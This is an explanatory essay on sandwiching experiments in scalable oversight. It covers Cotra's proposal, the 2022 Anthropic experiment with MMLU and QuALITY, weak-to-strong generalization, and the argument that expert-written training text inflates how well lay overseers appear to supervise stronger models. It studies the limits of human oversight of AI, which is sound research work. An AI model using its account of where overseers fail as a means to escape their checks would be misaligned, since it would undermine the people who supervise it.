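# Expert-written training text as a confound in sandwiching experiments

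## How a sandwiching experiment works

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can get reliable work out of an AI model that has more expertise than they do. The participants, who lack the knowledge or skill the task requires, question or train the model until its output satisfies them. The result is scored only afterwards, either by experts or against answers that experts prepared earlier. The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021, and a team at the AI company Anthropic ran a first, simplified version the following year.

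Researchers use these experiments to practice supervising systems that surpass every expert. How well the practice carries over depends partly on where the model's expertise came from. Today's models learned much of theirs from expert-written text, while a future system may have knowledge that nobody has written down.

### Why anyone runs these experiments

AI companies steer their language models largely by having people compare or rate the models' answers, then training the models to give more answers like the highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

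Milder forms of the problem already occur in ordinary software work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but when they missed a hidden defect, they had not produced the evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, though their success at finding defects varied considerably.

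Scalable oversight is the search for supervision methods that would keep working as models improve. These methods are hard to test, because if nobody can check a system's work, nobody can check whether a new way of supervising it succeeded. A sandwiching experiment avoids this problem by using a task that some people can check and others cannot. The second group supervises the model, and the first group takes no part until the end, when it checks the result.

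### Pretraining, fine-tuning and elicitation

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and articles. Knowing some medicine makes it easier to predict the text of a medical textbook, so the model learns a great deal of medicine. The true passages aren't marked as true, so it also learns the errors in other writing about illness.

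Fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses far less data, which developers choose for a purpose. The data may be sample answers, correct labels for questions, or people's ratings of the model's own output. Training on these ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, but a modest amount mostly changes which of the model's existing abilities show in its answers.

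Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability or knowledge it already has. Methods include fine-tuning the model, rewording the question, adding a few solved examples to the prompt, and asking for the reasoning before the answer. Participants in a sandwiching experiment are supposed to draw the missing expertise out of the model, rather than supply it themselves, and to know when they have succeeded.

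### Cotra's proposal

Cotra's leading example was health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could plausibly have given a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit would. But by default, it continued whatever text it received as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell that they were getting it.

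Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks such as giving health advice, which has no automatic score. Training on these tasks depends on somebody's opinion of the output, and the available people may not be able to judge it well. A program that plays Go, by contrast, can become better than any human without human judgement, because the rules of the game determine who won.

Researchers would first fine-tune a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts to see how well it can do under good supervision. They would then look for a way for people without that expertise to bring the model to the same level. Cotra suggested having people who cannot program train a model to write short functions. Another suggestion was to have people who speak only English or only French train a model to translate between the two, with the trainers given at most a dictionary for the other language. These people might get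 help from models that explain technical terms, from splitting a problem into pieces that many people judge separately, or from better ways of telling sound judgements from mistakes.

In a sandwiching experiment, the experts must be completely absent from the training process, and no data from them can enter it. Cotra's text left this condition in the background. In the comments below it, one reader said the condition made the problem interesting and expected many others to miss it. Cotra agreed, adding that the text should have stressed it more as a major goal. Without this condition the experiment loses its point, because a team that adds a few hundred expert-written answers to the fine-tuning data has trained a model under expert supervision, which nobody will be able to provide for a system that exceeds all experts.

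Cotra also argued that the results can be expected to carry over if two conditions are met. The same set of techniques must work in several domains and for overseers at several levels of ability, and researchers must have kept the experts' knowledge out of the tools that assist the overseers. There is then, according to Cotra, no particular reason for the techniques to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. This argument from continuity holds only if the slightly better model resembles the slightly worse one in whatever made the techniques work.

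### Three roles and two loops

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to build an experiment on the proposal. Their paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, also states the proposal more exactly, defining three roles.

- The non-expert participants understand what the task is and try in good faith to do it well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. They are the overseers.
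- The model has most or all of what the task requires, but does not reliably apply it.
- The expert evaluators can judge the work properly. Their verdicts are the expert ground truth, and the overseers do not see them.

The second role rests on a distinction between capability and alignment, which Bowman and colleagues define by observable behavior. A model is capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. A capable model is misaligned on that task if it performs poorly when simply asked to do it. GPT-3's health advice would count as misaligned in this sense, which does not imply bad intent.

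The work then runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the overseers try to bring the model to satisfactory performance, revising their approach until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to change the oversight technique and run the inner loop again. They hope to find a technique that makes the inner loop succeed on the first attempt, without input from the experts, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models.

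Participants in a sandwiching experiment may not consult experts or read what experts have written. In Bowman and colleagues' medical example, people with no clinical training would have to get only appropriate advice from the model without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many forms and accept only answers that the model gives consistently and for consistent reasons. The rule does not restrict the model's pretraining data, which already includes more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with outdated and debunked research and a good deal of uninformed social media.

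### The experiment of 2022

The experiment in the same paper is deliberately simple and relaxes the protocol in two ways. The overseers could only talk to the model, not train it further, and existing answer keys replaced live experts. The model was an assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Anthropic had fine-tuned with human feedback to be helpful in conversation.

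The experiment used two multiple-choice tasks with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU is a collection of exam questions at levels from high school to professional practice, and many of them require specialised knowledge that the overseers lacked. QuALITY asks about short stories of some 5,000 words. Anyone fluent in English could answer its questions after a careful reading, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so the researchers gave the overseers too little time for one, five minutes, and placed the full story in the model's conversation.

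Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The results exclude one person from each group who, working alone, did far better than the others (84% on MMLU, for example, against an average of 57%) and beat the model's best score. The exclusion follows from the design, which requires the model to be better at the task than the participants. But as Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, it also makes it harder to notice cases in which the model's help is useless.

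Participants typed freely in a chat window and could reset the conversation, which wiped the model's memory of it. They then chose an answer and stated their confidence. On MMLU, they learned to ask for individual facts and definitions before asking the whole question, and to ask about each option as a separate true-or-false question after a reset to expose contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

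Participants saw the correct answer after every question. This is an important departure from the protocol, because real overseers of a superhuman system would get no such feedback, and much of the difficulty is in working out without it whether a method is reliable. However, the participants do not seem to have learned much from the feedback, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

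| Condition | MMLU, % correct | Time-limited QuALITY, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Overseers with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Overseers with the model, weighted vote of all four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning twenty times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the version to answer from. This method used no human overseer, and it beat asking the model directly on both tasks. People working with the model scored roughly ten points higher still. The expert figures come from other sources. The 90% for MMLU is the test makers' guess at what a committee of specialists would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY is the measured score of human readers without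 a time limit.

The overseers also had to know when to trust an answer, and here the result was weaker than for accuracy. Access to the model raised average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. The pooled vote reached 99% confidence, the highest available, on 84 questions, and was right on 81% of them. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they knew little about the subject themselves. Bowman and colleagues do not regard plain conversation as an adequate way to oversee more capable systems, partly because questions like these are fairly common on the web, so the model had in effect had some training for the task.

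### How much of the gap the overseers closed

Raw percentages are hard to compare across tasks, because the distance between layperson and expert differs. Burns and colleagues introduced a measure that takes the distance into account, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

The weak score is what the overseer achieves alone, and the ceiling is the best attainable score. A value of 0 means the method added nothing to the weak score, and a value of 1 means it closed the whole gap to the ceiling.

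Bowman and colleagues did not compute this measure, since it appeared a year after their paper, but we can calculate it from their figures if we use the expert estimates as the ceiling. For MMLU the result is (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 / 32.8, or about 0.55. For QuALITY it is (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 / 44.9, or about 0.63. The overseers closed somewhat more than half the gap on both tasks.

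These numbers are only an illustration. Four people answering 100 questions each gives 400 answers per condition, and even if all 400 are treated as independent, which is generous, the MMLU value could lie anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.75. The measure also doesn't show how the gap closed. An overseer who merely copied the model's best answers would have gained 8.4 of the 18.2 points on MMLU and 18.3 of the 28.2 on QuALITY. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations. They suspect that the rest of the MMLU gain arose partly because participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on everything else.

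### The version without people

Experiments with human participants are slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised a measure called "performance gap recovered" for weak-to-strong experiments, which replace the human overseer with a small model. The researchers first fine-tune the small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples, which it does with many mistakes. Next they fine-tune a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the correct labels and use its score as the ceiling.

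The hope is that the large model will not learn the small one's mistakes, because pretraining has already given it a good grasp of the task. The weak labels would then only need to elicit that knowledge by indicating which task is wanted. The large models in this study consistently outscored their weak supervisors, but on most tasks plain fine-tuning left them well short of the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues note that their setup resembles sandwiching, with weak and strong models in place of Cotra's weak and strong humans. However, the human overseer in a sandwiching experiment can ask questions, notice a contradiction and change tactics, whereas the small model only provides labels. Any improvement has to come from how the large model generalises from those labels.

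### Sandwiching since 2022

The figures in the table are historical. A sandwiching experiment needs a task on which experts still clearly outperform the model, and such tasks have become harder to find as models have improved. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which looks for settings where people and models correct each other's errors, reports that many candidate datasets lacked either room for improvement or reliable reference answers.

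Much of the later work has also replaced people with models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes itself as continuing the work of Cotra and the 2022 experiment, but it uses weaker models as judges and examines whether a debate between stronger models gives those judges a better signal for training.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three roles but fills them differently. The task is to write the requirements document for a website, which tells programmers what to build. The non-expert starts with one vague sentence, asking for, say, a recipe-sharing platform. A model breaks the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose among or rank a few options at each one. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The score is the share of the intended requirements that the finished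 document satisfies. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, the method raised the score from 0.359 under free conversation to 0.554. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it raised the score from 0.503 to 0.670.

In the main comparison, which covered 37 cases, a second language model simulated the non-expert user and a third did the expert's marking. One hired person without the relevant expertise worked through ten further cases, and the score rose during the interaction there too. The simulated user had the full list of intended requirements from the start and played someone unable to spell them out. The method therefore recovers the user's own wishes, whereas Cotra's overseers were to draw out medical, legal or linguistic knowledge they had never had.

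## The argument that expert text distorts the result

In a sandwiching experiment on medical advice, the lay overseers are not allowed to consult medical textbooks, but the model they question has learned from many of them. If they get sound advice from the model, they may have found a way to supervise a system that knows more than they do, or they may have indirectly looked up what doctors wrote.

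### The premises

The worry can be set out as an argument with three premises.

1. The expertise that let the non-experts succeed was in the model's training text, where experts had stated, explained or applied it.
2. An equally able model that had not learned this expertise from expert text would have been harder to oversee by the same method.
3. In a system that surpasses every expert, the knowledge that matters will be knowledge that no expert has written down.

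Therefore, the non-experts' success does not show that their method would work on such a system.

The argument implies that a successful experiment gives less reason to expect the method to work on a system that surpasses all experts, though the method might still work. The argument does not apply to failed experiments, because people who cannot get reliable answers about subjects that thousands of experts have explained in print are unlikely to do better on subjects that nobody has explained.

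Premise 1 is an empirical claim that researchers have to establish for each model and task. It fits the MMLU half of the 2022 experiment well, because Bowman and colleagues expected the model to have a good deal of subject knowledge from pretraining that the participants lacked. It fits QuALITY less well, because there the participants lacked reading time, not expertise. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small model of 124 million parameters only on neuroscience text, using 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and it matched human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. The literature was enough for that task, although a larger model trained on far more text might reach the same score in a different way. Researchers also need to define Premise 1 before they can test it, since a model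 may combine two published facts into a conclusion that nobody published.

Premise 2 is also empirical, and most of the dispute is about it. The other two premises establish only that today's models and future ones get their expertise from different sources. Many differences between them are harmless, and Cotra expects techniques to carry over, which assumes that this difference is harmless too. Relevant evidence includes comparisons of how easily people can draw out written and unwritten knowledge, comparisons of real supervision with a placebo, human studies that vary the source of expertise, and models trained without the expert text.

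Premise 3 is partly true by definition and partly a forecast. If a system uses knowledge that no expert has, then no expert has written that knowledge down. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. The forecast is about how much of a system's work will be like this. A system that designs a new drug would rely on its own discoveries but also on a great deal of textbook pharmacology, which people could check much as they do now. The closest available evidence comes from tasks whose answers no expert had written when the model was trained.

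### Why this is a confound

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one a researcher wants to study, so that either could have produced the result. In the 2022 experiment, people scored 18 points higher on MMLU with the model than alone. They had started using a method of questioning, but they had also gained access to a model trained on the relevant textbooks. Nobody tested the method with a model that had not been trained on those textbooks, so the gain could have come from the method, the written expertise, or a combination of the two.

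Comparing the participants with the model alone removes part of the problem. The model had the same training text when it answered by itself, so the text alone cannot explain why people working with it scored ten points above its own best result. Those points came from what the participants already knew and what their questioning added. However, the questioning may have added so much only because the model could draw on well-explained expert material. Statisticians call this dependence of one factor's effect on another an interaction, and measuring it requires varying the source of the expertise as well as the method.

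### A design that varies both

The simplest such design has four conditions. Researchers vary the supervision, which is either real or a placebo that carries no information about which answers are right. For example, they could shuffle the overseers' verdicts among the questions before training the model on them, so that the model sees the same questions and the same number of approvals, but with the approvals assigned at random.

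The experimenters also vary how the model learned the task. One model learned it from expert text, and the other learned it some other way, perhaps from simulations or raw measurements. The two models need matched competence, meaning that they reach the same score when experts supervise them. Otherwise the text-trained model might do better just because it is better at the task.

The figures below are invented. Both models score 90% under expert supervision.

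| Source of the model's competence | Placebo supervision, % correct | Real supervision, % correct | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert text | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| Another source | 48 | 54 | 6 |

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains, or the difference of differences:

(80 − 68) − (54 − 48) = 12 − 6 = 6 points

On these numbers, half of the supervision's gain with the text-trained model depended on the expert text. A team that ran only the usual experiment would see the 80% and, if its overseers scored 45% unaided, might credit the method with a gain of 35 points. The supervision itself contributed 12 points, and would have contributed 6 without the expert text.

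The raw difference can understate the problem because the models' placebo scores leave them unequal room to improve. The text-trained model is 22 points short of 90%, and real supervision adds 12 points, or 0.55 of that gap. The other model is 42 points short, and supervision adds 6, or 0.14 of the gap. This fraction is the performance gap recovered, with the placebo score in place of the weak overseer's score.

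If supervision instead raised the second model from 48% to 60%, it would add 12 points in either case. The difference of differences would be zero, and the method's contribution would not depend on expert text. But the overseers would still get 60% from one model and 80% from an equally capable one. The gains are therefore the right measure of the method's contribution, while the final scores matter more to someone who has to rely on the output.

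An experiment of this kind needs many more answers than the one in 2022. With 400 answers in each of the four conditions, the six-point difference would have a margin of error of about nine points, even if every answer were independent. Reducing the margin to three points would take roughly 3,700 answers per condition.

The bigger obstacle is finding the second model. A comment under *Artificial Sandwiching*, a forum post about running such experiments with models in every role, suggests moving from language to chess and using AlphaZero as the expert. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its judgements don't come from chess books. Chess also has a large literature, so researchers could in principle train one model on annotated games and another by self-play, and match them for strength. But only the model trained on annotated games could discuss its moves in English. Unless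 the researchers gave both models the same command of language, the difference in language ability would be a new confound.

### How expert text can help a lay overseer

Expert text can give a model much more than isolated facts. For example, a woman who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, might ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Doctors usually advise taking paracetamol instead, because combining ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Suppose the overseer knows none of this.

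Expert text may contain the answer. Patient leaflets and guides to drug interactions state it outright, often in nearly the same words, so the overseer only has to get the model to repeat the text.

Expert text also supplies the format of the question. Pharmacy exams include questions about which of four painkillers suits a patient on warfarin. A model that has seen thousands of these questions has learned what examiners are looking for, and an overseer who phrases a question as multiple choice may get a better answer without knowing why. Some developers add question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data, which strengthens the effect.

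Expert-written text also sets out standards for judging an answer. Clinical guidelines and marking schemes describe what good advice about warfarin includes, such as a question about other medicines and a warning to watch for black stools. If the overseer asks the model to criticise its own reply, the criticism will follow standards that doctors wrote, even though no doctor takes part in the experiment.

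The experts' arguments may help most, because a layperson can follow them. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and hampers platelets, the blood cells that begin a clot. Warfarin reduces the proteins that make the clot hold. An overseer can ask about each step in a separate conversation and see whether the answers agree. Teachers have spent decades improving this explanation for beginners. A system that discovered a new drug interaction in raw patient records would have to produce its own explanation, which a layperson might not be able to check.

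Finally, a model can pick up the manner of a reliable authority. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group truthful authors into a "persona" because these authors tend to share beliefs and a writing style, as the BBC and the *New York Times* do in the paper's example. On this account, the model infers from the preceding text whether the writer fits the persona and continues accordingly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect: pretrained models gave the correct ending of a sentence a lower probability after false sentences than after true ones. An overseer who writes about warfarin in the tone of a hospital leaflet may therefore improve the answer without judging anything. The persona hypothesis leaves open whether the model groups authors by their truthfulness or by surface features that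 correlate with it.

The notes that participants kept in the 2022 experiment are consistent with this argument. They learned to trust most of the facts the model presented and to distrust its long chains of reasoning and its arithmetic. They therefore found it more dependable when the training text already contained the answer than when the model had to work it out. These are a few people's impressions of a 2022 model, and current models reason far better, so the contrast may have shrunk.

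### Contamination and leaked answers

Researchers know how to fix two other faults that can inflate the score of a sandwiching experiment. The first is benchmark contamination, in which the training data includes the test questions or their answers. Writing new questions fixes this, but it does not remove the effect of expert text. If a pharmacist wrote a new question about warfarin, no existing model would have seen it, but the model would still have learned from leaflets, exams and textbook explanations about the drug.

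Experts' answers can also leak to the overseer, or into the method, during the experiment. Besides the answers shown to participants in 2022, a second leak came from the best prompting method for MMLU, which began by showing the model five questions with their correct answers. In a separate condition without written reasoning, five such examples raised the model's score from 57.2% to 61.9%. Bowman and colleagues point out that this makes the comparison somewhat artificial, since overseers of a system beyond all experts would have no such examples. Researchers can prevent these leaks by locking the answers away until scoring, but this doesn't remove the influence of expert text that the model learned from before the experiment began.

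### How the objection developed

In March 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguished two projects in comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. One was to get GPT-3 to apply the medical knowledge it had already absorbed. The other, more ambitious project was to make a system perform "better" than its training data, in a certain sense. Yudkowsky took sandwiching to be the ambitious project, and Cotra replied that there was room for both. Under the present objection, experiments in which the model's expertise comes from expert text belong to the less ambitious project instead, because people are drawing out knowledge the model has already absorbed.

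Yudkowsky also wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in an experiment and might have been necessary for its success. Examples in the comments included a model that could not yet understand human psychology in detail and a situation that stayed the same between training and testing. Another such condition is that experts had already written about the subject.

"Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022) partly concedes the objection by acknowledging that the web had given the model practice at multiple-choice questions. It predicts that oversight will matter most when people ask a model to do something more substantially different from what it was trained to do. This concession covers the format of the task, but the objection also applies to the subject matter. An essay question about warfarin would be a less familiar format, but the model would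 still have learned the pharmacology from the same books.

Burns and colleagues called this worry pretraining leakage and warned that it could make their weak-to-strong results too optimistic. *Weak-to-Strong (W2S)*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, restates it with the example of GPT-4, whose training data already contains medical questions and answers in some form. The chapter raises this point about weak-to-strong experiments but not about the 2022 sandwiching experiment it also describes, although it applies there too.

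In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation win in the long run, a conclusion known as the bitter lesson. On one reading, they beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, asks whose knowledge a language model relies on. The question also matters for sandwiching experiments, because a model trained mainly on human writing is a doubtful stand-in for one that has surpassed that writing.

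### The reply from mixed true and false text

Defenders of sandwiching can answer that expert text is only part of what a model learns from. Besides a leaflet on warfarin, the training text may include a forum post that calls ibuprofen harmless because it needs no prescription, and old textbooks contain advice that doctors have since dropped. A lay overseer doesn't know the subject well enough to tell which sources are right. An overseer who still gets true answers from the model reliably, and with good reason to trust them, has done much more than look something up. Bowman and colleagues see the general task this way too, saying that progress will very likely require ways to extract trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

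The models of the time repeated human errors. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A larger model can imitate these misconceptions more faithfully, and the largest models they tested were generally the least truthful.

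More training does not steadily remove the problem either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which the model first sees claims that are either true and sound true or false and sound false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then has to judge claims whose truth doesn't match how they sound, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has learned what sounds true will do badly. During pretraining, models switched back and forth between following what is true and what sounds true.

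Two further points support the reply. Cross-examination works by finding contradictions, and a false claim can contradict a true one whether or not anybody has published either, so the method does not depend on where the knowledge came from. Today's experiments may even be harder than the real task in one respect, because a fact that nobody has discussed has no popular myth competing with it.

This defeats the cruder form of the objection, that the overseers merely retrieve a stored answer. If a model could just as easily give wrong advice about warfarin, a layperson who reliably gets the right advice from it has solved a real problem of trust. Overseers of more capable systems will face the same problem, since those systems will probably also have learned from human writing that contains errors.

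The reply does not show that premise 2 is false. In the warfarin case the overseer chooses among claims that people have already made, and expert text may supply the signs that make the choice possible. The simplest sign is frequency. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) considers a model that just reproduces the frequencies in its training data. Suppose that half of the texts give the correct answer and the other half are divided evenly among N different errors. The model then gives the correct answer with probability 0.5 and each error with probability 0.5/N, which is 0.1 if there are five errors. In that case, an overseer who asks the question twenty times can expect about ten correct answers and two of each error, and will nearly always be right to accept the most common answer. Neither the overseer nor the model needs to understand pharmacology. The method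 works because the experts agreed in print while the errors varied, so it gives the overseer no such help on a subject that no expert has written about.

The same paper tests whether training favours the truth once this advantage is gone. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it compares the probability of the correct answer with that of all the errors together. The result depended on how the errors arose. When the false answers in the training data followed a rule that the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it, although the correct answer was still more probable than the false one the rule selected. Medical myths often follow such a rule. For example, the belief that anything sold without a prescription is harmless gives the same wrong answer about many drugs. A model's tendency towards the truth may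 therefore be weakest on the questions where a layperson most needs help.

A reader of Cotra's proposal described two extremes in the comments below it. At one extreme, the model has a good picture of medicine but adds typical human mistakes when it imitates people, so an overseer only has to get it to stop adding them. At the other, the model has a mass of medical statements and no way to tell good advice from nonsense, so only an outside source of truth could help. If lay overseers succeed without such a source, that suggests the model is closer to the first extreme on the subject they tested. But the model may be closer to that extreme because doctors have written so much about medicine, and so consistently.

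## What counts as knowledge retrieved from text

If lay overseers succeed because doctors have written so much about medicine, the model they question is in some sense retrieving what doctors wrote. But the model learns from that writing by adjusting billions of numbers, not by storing the documents, and the same adjustments let it answer questions that no document covers. The argument about expert text therefore requires a way to measure how much an answer depends on that text.

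Two questions look as if they should settle it: did any expert know the answer, and did any expert write it down?

| What the model does | Did any expert know it? | Did any expert write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a leaflet's sentence about warfarin and ibuprofen | Yes | Yes, in the same words |
| States the same fact in different words | Yes | Yes |
| Draws a conclusion from facts in two separate papers | Perhaps not | The facts, but not the conclusion |
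| Finds a pattern in patients' posts about side effects | No | No, but patients wrote the evidence |
| Answers more questions correctly than any one author, because the authors' errors cancel | Some expert knew each answer, but none knew them all | Yes, mixed with wrong answers |
| Learns a skill from outcomes, without any text | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The first two rows count as retrieval under any definition. A word-for-word copy is easier to detect than a paraphrase, and researchers have tests for memorised benchmark answers, but an overseer who gets a paraphrase is still receiving what a pharmacist wrote.

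Further down the table, the two answers can differ. Experienced nurses may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say how they know, so they know something that no expert has written. A model could learn to make the same prediction from hospital records. A program that learns chess only by playing against itself may find openings that masters have known and published for centuries. Both answers are then yes, although the program retrieved nothing, because the questions cover what people knew and wrote and not how the model learned it.

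### Conclusions from separate documents

Suppose one paper reports that a new heart drug blocks a certain liver enzyme, and another reports that this enzyme breaks down warfarin. Together, the papers imply that the heart drug makes warfarin build up in the blood, so a patient taking both could bleed. If nobody has read both papers, no expert knows this, even though experts wrote everything needed to work it out.

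Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested how well a model makes such connections. They gave fictional names to everything in a large network of real facts, so that the model could not have learned any of it in pretraining. They divided the facts among simulated experts, each of whom wrote about one small area. A one-billion-parameter model learned nearly all the individual facts. On questions that needed one fact from each of two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations often occur together. It scored over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step before answering.

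The training text also included up to 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts, and the score rose steadily with the number of these examples. The experts' writing therefore gave the model practice in combining facts as well as the facts themselves. The percentages come from a small model, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the intermediate step turns the problem into two easier ones, each of which some expert could answer. Writing it also lets a lay overseer check each step separately.

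### Truth with distortions, or a mixture of statements

The example of patients' posts comes from a 2021 exchange in the comments below Cotra's post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began the exchange by describing the two extremes mentioned above, in which a model learns either the truth plus writers' distortions of it or only a mixture of statements. Demski thought the reality was somewhere in between.

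The commenter magfrump disagreed with this way of dividing the possibilities, arguing that much professional judgement is a calculation that people can do only by intuition but a computer could do easily. For example, a small neural network with 5,000 parameters might be able to predict the severity of a drug's side effects from 15 facts about the patient. GPT-3 might have learned this calculation from the many Reddit posts it had read about side effects, even though medical science probably could not have found it.

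Demski asked whether GPT-3 would itself use the calculation, or whether its imitations of patients would merely show the pattern to anyone who analysed them. If GPT-3 had the knowledge but did not output it, getting it to do so would be alignment work, but Demski doubted that mining its imitations for statistics would be. Magfrump replied that GPT-3 would probably copy people's way of separating truth from error where that was simple enough. Demski found this hard to reconcile with the example, in which medical science has no such calculation to copy. GPT-3 would be retrieving knowledge from expert text if it copied a doctor's calculation, but not if it found one that no doctor has.

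The two extremes predict different experiences for a lay overseer who asks how badly a drug will affect a 70-year-old with weak kidneys. If the model has learned the correct calculation along with the ways posters distort it, the overseer's main task is to stop it imitating anxious or careless posters. Once that works, the answer should stay much the same whether the question sounds like a frightened patient or a pharmacist, and the same technique should work for other drugs. The model should also handle a combination of age, dose and illness that no poster has described, because it can apply the calculation to new values.

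If the model has only a mixture of what different people have written, its answer depends on how the question is worded. A question worded fearfully brings out what frightened people write. The overseer may find that two answers contradict each other but cannot tell which is right without an outside source, such as hospital records. For an unusual patient, the model can only draw on posts about patients who seem similar.

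Even then, the overseer could have the model write a thousand posts as patients who fit this description and count how many complain of dizziness. The count could reveal a real pattern even if the model never distinguishes true statements from false ones. But if patients often blame the drug for a symptom of their illness, the count will reflect that mistake.

Demski expected a model with hidden competence in medicine to have it in many other professions too, depending mainly on how much people discuss each profession online.

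Sandwiching experiments are poorly suited to testing the side-effects case. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, expected a text model to arrive at the advice a human expert would give, not to discover conditions and treatments unknown to experts. Doctors can score expert advice. But if the model produced a side-effects calculation unknown to them, they would have no basis for marking it correct and might mark it wrong.

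### When the authors' errors cancel

A model can outperform everyone it learned from without discovering anything new. Suppose 101 doctors answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time.

A model trained on the doctors' answers learns how often they gave each one. How it uses these proportions depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as the doctors did, so it is right about 60% of the time. At a temperature near 0, it almost always gives the most common answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote.

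Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a perfect imitator needs a low temperature to beat the best of its teachers, if all of them answer the same questions equally often. With *k* experts, the imitator's probability of giving answer *y* to question *x* is the average of theirs:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k

Its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Choosing the most probable answer each time removes this limit.

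They then demonstrated the effect in chess by training small models, with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of Lichess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. At a temperature close to 0, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at roughly 1450 to 1500, which would normally score more than nine points in ten games against a 1000-rated player. The model trained on players up to 1300 also reached about 1500. The improvement came largely from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions where a single blunder can decide the game.

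The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves in common positions. They suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Presumably players rated 1500 share weaknesses, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most voters make. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not take the result as evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter essay on the result, similarly describes the model as extracting information from a group, like averaging a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox.

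Abreu and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to errors that people share. When the simulated experts' errors were independent, 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right were enough to train a model to over 80% accuracy. With shared misconceptions, the model needs experts who write mainly about what they know.

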